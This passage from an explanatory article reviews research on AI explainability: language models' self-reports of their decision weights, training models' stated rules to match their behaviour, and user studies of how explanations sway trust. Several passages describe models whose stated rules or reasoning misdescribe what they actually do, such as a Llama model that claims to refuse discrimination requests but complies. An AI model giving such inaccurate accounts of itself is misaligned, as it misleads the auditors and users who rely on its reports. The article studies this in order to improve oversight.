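The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never contained the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used those to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature.

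The weights GPT-4o reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it used, and the correlation for the smaller model was 0.50. Without this training, the models' reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with those weights, so the trained models weren't just relying on what people usually like. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This second round of training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the experiment hadn't given them.

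A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, and even 0.75 corresponds to only about 56%. Someone who used such a report to predict a close choice would often be wrong. But these correlations are much better evidence of self-knowledge than GPT-4's score on the lizard rules, because here the models couldn't infer the answer from examples in the prompt.

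Related experiments had similar results. According to Plunkett and colleagues, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, and these models predicted it better than other models trained on the same data did.

It isn't clear that any of this involves a model inspecting its own computation. Training a model on risky choices might also teach it to call itself risk-seeking. A model that predicts its own answer might work out the answer and then describe it, which would reveal nothing about the reasons for it. A correct report is useful for predicting the model wherever the report comes from, but its origin matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how the model reaches its decisions.

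Developers can train models to report their rules accurately. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) started with a small Llama model that said it would not respond to requests involving discrimination, but complied when a user wanted an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. They rewarded the model when its stated rules matched its behaviour. Such training can change the statements to fit the behaviour, or the behaviour to fit the statements. Training only the statements raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training only the behaviour reduced the model's failure rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%.

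Training only a model's statements about its rules leaves the model as harmful as before, and it can make the rules sound worse. Pres and colleagues imagine a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". No developer would want that policy, and a model trained to give plausible explanations would probably describe a better one. But if the model states its actual rule, an auditor can tell that it will refuse harmless questions about bombs and help with dangerous requests that avoid the word.

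## Experiments on which rules people believe

A true statement of a model's rule helps an auditor only if the auditor believes it and draws the right conclusions from it. Most law students in the bail study trusted a classifier after reading rules that hid its use of race, so trust is a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful. Other researchers have tested what makes people accept a rule and whether reading one helps them predict what a model will do.

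### Longer rules can seem more plausible

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) asked paid online crowd workers which of two rules was more plausible. Learning programs had produced the rules from four datasets, on traffic deaths by country, quality of life in cities, film ratings, and poisonous and edible mushrooms. The researchers chose these subjects because people could understand the rules but couldn't easily check them. The two rules in a pair usually covered about the same number of cases and were about equally accurate, so neither had much more support in the data. Across five experiments, the researchers collected 2,958 judgements from 390 people in the United States, the UK and Canada.

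The first experiment tested whether people prefer short rules. The table gives the correlation between a rule's extra length and people's preference for it. A positive number means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Dataset | Pairs of rules | Judgements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic deaths | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
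| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

Only the correlations for quality of life and mushrooms are statistically significant, and both favour longer rules. But the mushroom result comes from only ten pairs, so some other difference between those rules could explain it.

Two rules from the mushroom data show why a longer rule might appeal. The first, "if it smells foul, it is poisonous", covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms. The second covers 2,192 and has five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a stalk that is silky above the ring. Neither rule covers any edible mushrooms. The first is much easier to use, but the second reads more like a description of a poisonous mushroom.

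This preference conflicts with the usual aim of keeping rules short. Short rules are quicker to read, and a learning program with no length limit can describe each training example separately, which is useless for new cases. Many extraction methods, such as REFNE, therefore limit length. But shortening a rule may make it less convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an older study in which medical experts rejected a program's rules as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight for every attribute.

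If conditions are added to a rule to please readers, they may wrongly conclude that the network needs them. Longer explanations can also be harder to use. In another study that Fürnkranz and colleagues cite, people answered questions about larger models more slowly and less accurately.

### Misreading "and"

Extra detail can make a statement seem more likely. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1983), people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

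Preferring a longer rule isn't necessarily the same mistake. For any conditions $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A),$$

but the probability of an outcome $C$ given both conditions can be higher or lower than its probability given $A$ alone. Suppose 60 of 100 white mushrooms are poisonous, and so are all 20 of the white ones that smell foul. The rule "white means poisonous" is right 60% of the time, and "white and foul-smelling means poisonous" is right every time, although it covers fewer mushrooms.

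Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the narrower explanation that people misread the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" invites both groups, not just the colleagues who are also friends. Similarly, a reader could take "English-language films and films released in 2010" to include every film in either group, which would make the longer rule look more general than the shorter one.

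The researchers gave new workers the same pairs of rules after testing them with rules whose conditions contradicted each other. Only people who understood that nothing could meet both conditions went on to the main task. The correlation between rule length and people's preference fell from 0.20 to −0.03 for quality of life, but only from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushrooms. Misreading "and" may therefore explain the preference for longer rules about quality of life, but not all of the preference for longer rules about mushrooms.

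However, the failure rate rose with the new entry quiz, from 11% to 31% for quality of life and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The workers who passed may have been more careful readers in general, which could also have changed their preferences.

### What else makes a rule convincing

In a third experiment, the workers saw how often each rule about films was right. For example, one rule predicted that English-language films get bad ratings and was right for 518 of 995 films (52%). Another applied only to English-language films from 2010 and was right for 29 of 55 (53%). The second percentage is far less certain, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points compared with 3 for the first. The workers tended to prefer rules with higher percentages (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films a rule covered had no clear effect.

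Other workers rated how relevant each condition seemed. For quality of life and films, people tended to prefer the rule that contained the highest-rated condition, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.22. One condition that seems relevant may be enough to make a whole rule convincing. The researchers found no such effect for traffic deaths, perhaps because most of the conditions there were geographic regions, which don't look like causes of accidents.

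The evidence on familiarity is weaker. People often assume that the better-known of two things is also the larger or more important. For example, many think Hong Kong is bigger than Chongqing, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. Fürnkranz and colleagues estimated each condition's familiarity from how central its Wikipedia article is in the network of links between articles. This measure did not correlate significantly with people's preferences in any of the three datasets they tested. The measure is indirect, so familiarity may still matter.

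People also seem to trust rules whose conditions belong together. In earlier work by Paulheim, they were more willing to accept that a city has a high quality of life because it is a European capital of culture with many book publishers than because it is one where many airlines were founded. Researchers have since changed a rule learner to favour related conditions, with little loss of accuracy. If several rules match a network equally well, choosing the most coherent one doesn't lower fidelity. But a reader could easily take the coherence as a sign that the network reasons that way.

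The workers in these experiments judged rules about cities and mushrooms, not rules about a model. The results are therefore only about plausibility, and finding out what people learn about a system from its explanations requires other experiments.

### Knowing the reason without predicting the advice

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, invented a system that advised people with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. It followed fixed rules, such as advising a lower dose before more than 17 minutes of exercise and a higher dose after less than six hours of sleep. In each of two experiments, 45 people in three groups of 15 imagined that they were patients.

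One group received rule-based explanations, which stated the threshold at which the advice would change. A second group received example-based explanations, which described a similar past situation where the same advice was correct and another where different advice was correct. The third group received only the advice.

In the first experiment, participants saw the advice for 18 situations. They then had to predict it for 30 new ones and say which of three factors had decided it. The group that had read rules was clearly better at naming the factor than the group without explanations, which still named it correctly nearly 70% of the time (guessing would give 33%). But the rule group wasn't significantly better at predicting the advice. Someone can know that exercise matters and still not remember whether 15 minutes is enough to change the dose. Many participants said they found it hard to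 apply the explanations to new situations.

With only 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in prediction. Its results still give a good reason not to rely on people's own reports of how well they understand a system. The rule group reported a better understanding than the group without explanations, but across all participants, the correlation between reported understanding and correct predictions was −0.007.

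In the second experiment, the system's advice was wrong a third of the time, and participants got feedback during a practice round so they could learn when to ignore it. Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, but neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions.

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. That is plausible, but their measure counts correct and incorrect advice together, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from people following incorrect advice. The result for rules also only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and only after the researchers excluded one participant who had followed the advice a third of the time. The evidence that examples are persuasive is much stronger.

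### Faithful and random highlights

In the insulin experiments, every explanation was true of the system. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, compared true explanations with meaningless ones. They asked 327 people, of whom 286 gave valid responses, to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then to label the same tweets again after seeing a classifier's answers.

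Each classifier labeled 97%, 76% or 3% of the tweets correctly. Some participants were given an explanation, which consisted of four highlighted words in each tweet. Faithful explanations highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier, and the others highlighted random words. When the 97% classifier received only the highlighted words, it gave the same label as for the whole tweet 98% of the time with faithful highlights and 74% of the time with random ones.

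The last column of the table shows how often people switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one, as a share of the times they could have done so.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Trust score from a questionnaire | Switched to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
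| | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| | None | 2.0 | 9% |

The classifier's accuracy affected reported trust more than the highlights did. Random highlights reduced trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy, so people noticed bad explanations in that case. But when the classifier with 97% accuracy made a mistake, people were most likely to go along with it if they had seen faithful highlights. A faithful explanation can highlight the word that made a classifier call a harmless tweet offensive, and a reader may then start to find that word offensive too.

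This finding needs a larger study. The best classifier made so few mistakes that each person had at most one chance to follow a wrong prediction, and each group had only about 30 people. The gap between 36% and 6% therefore comes from about ten people, and there was no such gap with the 76% classifier, which made more mistakes.

The experiment also leaves out the most worrying kind of explanation, one that looks meaningful but misdescribes the model. Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that future research should test this kind. Random highlights are unfaithful, but they usually look like nonsense as well.

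Participants also confused accuracy with predictability. The classifier with 3% accuracy always gave the opposite label to the one with 97% accuracy, so anyone who could recognise offensive tweets could have predicted both equally well. Participants still rated the 3% classifier as much less predictable, with scores of about 2 compared with 3 for the 97% classifier.

### Explanations from language models

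People often ask language models questions that they can't answer themselves, unlike the question of whether a tweet is offensive. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by showing high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

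Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the model's answers. Each of the other four groups also saw one of the following: the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. The table gives the results in percentages.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Accepted answers that were wrong |
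|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 | 47.3 |
| Supporting argument | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 | 40.9 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 43.6 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 | 41.9 |

People accepted wrong answers most often after reading a supporting argument and least often after reading arguments for and against. But each of these percentages comes from only about 100 judgements. Even if all the judgements were independent, the margin of error for the difference between these two groups would be

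$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{100} + \frac{0.469 \times 0.531}{100}} \approx 0.14,$$

or 14 percentage points, which is more than the observed difference of 11. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each person judged four wrong answers. The difference of 4 points between a supporting argument and no explanation is very weak evidence of harm.

Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, shown in the last column of the table. They write that explanations increase it, but it was highest with no explanation. People who read a supporting argument accepted more wrong answers, but the number of right answers they accepted rose by more, so the wrong share was smaller. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people without an explanation would accept about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so 47% of the accepted answers would be wrong.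 With a supporting argument, they would accept about 74 right ones and 58 wrong ones, or 44% wrong. The researchers suggest that people without an explanation knew too little to tell good answers from bad.

The results also don't support their conclusion that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning did about as well as those who saw the arguments, and people who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Arguments for and against are still promising, since people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often, but a larger trial would have to confirm this.

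The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the supporting arguments but only 56.5% of the full reasoning traces. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the supporting arguments after being given the answer and told to explain why it was correct, so they couldn't show how R1 had reached its answer. R1 wrote the full reasoning before answering, though a model's written reasoning may not be faithful.

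People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't. Their judgements were correct 56% of the time when they found it helpful and 67% of the time when they didn't. Feeling that they understood the model was associated with agreeing with it more often, but not with judging its answers more accurately.

Palod and colleagues also summarise related experiments. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but showing sources or inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw one explanation at a time trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones.

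### Being persuaded and being able to predict

An explanation can persuade readers to accept a model's output without helping them predict what the model will do with a new input, including when it will make a mistake. An official who believed the law explained Bench-Capon's welfare network would accept its decisions, but wouldn't predict that it approves 30-year-olds.

To measure how well people predict a model's output, researchers have to stop them from scoring well just by knowing the right answers. If a model is 90% accurate, someone who always gives the correct label predicts its output 90% of the time without understanding the model. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a test that avoids this by showing people an image, its correct label and an explanation, then asking them to predict the model's label. Knowing what is in the image gives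 them no advantage, so they need the explanation to spot the model's mistakes.

Satisfaction surveys are much less useful for this purpose. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations, correct or not, make users more satisfied. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a similar effect in a 1978 psychology study, in which people agreed to a small request more often when it came with a reason, even a nonsensical one. For a larger request, the quality of the reason did matter.

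No format is clearly best at helping people predict a model's output. Anchors is a method that produces local rules. Its developers found that explanations helped people predict a classifier's output and do so faster, according to Papenmeier and colleagues. But the study tested the same people with and without explanations, so practice could account for some of the improvement. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which people trusted rules more than examples when making real decisions, but trusted examples more in simplified tasks. The two formats didn't differ significantly in how well people and the AI performed together.

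A larger study, with 1,150 players of an online drawing game, suggests that examples can make a model seem better than it is. According to *EUCA* (2021), players who saw drawings similar to their own felt they understood the AI better and thought it more capable. Drawings from other categories didn't always have this effect, partly because they revealed the AI's limits. An explanation that shows people where a model fails may be more useful, even if it lowers their opinion of the model.

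Experts might be harder to persuade than crowd workers, but the expert studies listed in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) are small too. One tested how well explanations helped 41 medical practitioners trust a clinical system to the right degree. Another measured both trust and diagnostic accuracy in 44 cardiologists, which makes it possible to check whether greater trust came with better decisions.

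Experts' knowledge also affects which explanations they prefer. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes research in which pathologists preferred simple visual explanations that matched how they make diagnoses. Such explanations are easier to check against a slide. But if developers chose explanations based on doctors' preferences, they could discard a useful warning like the asthma rule.
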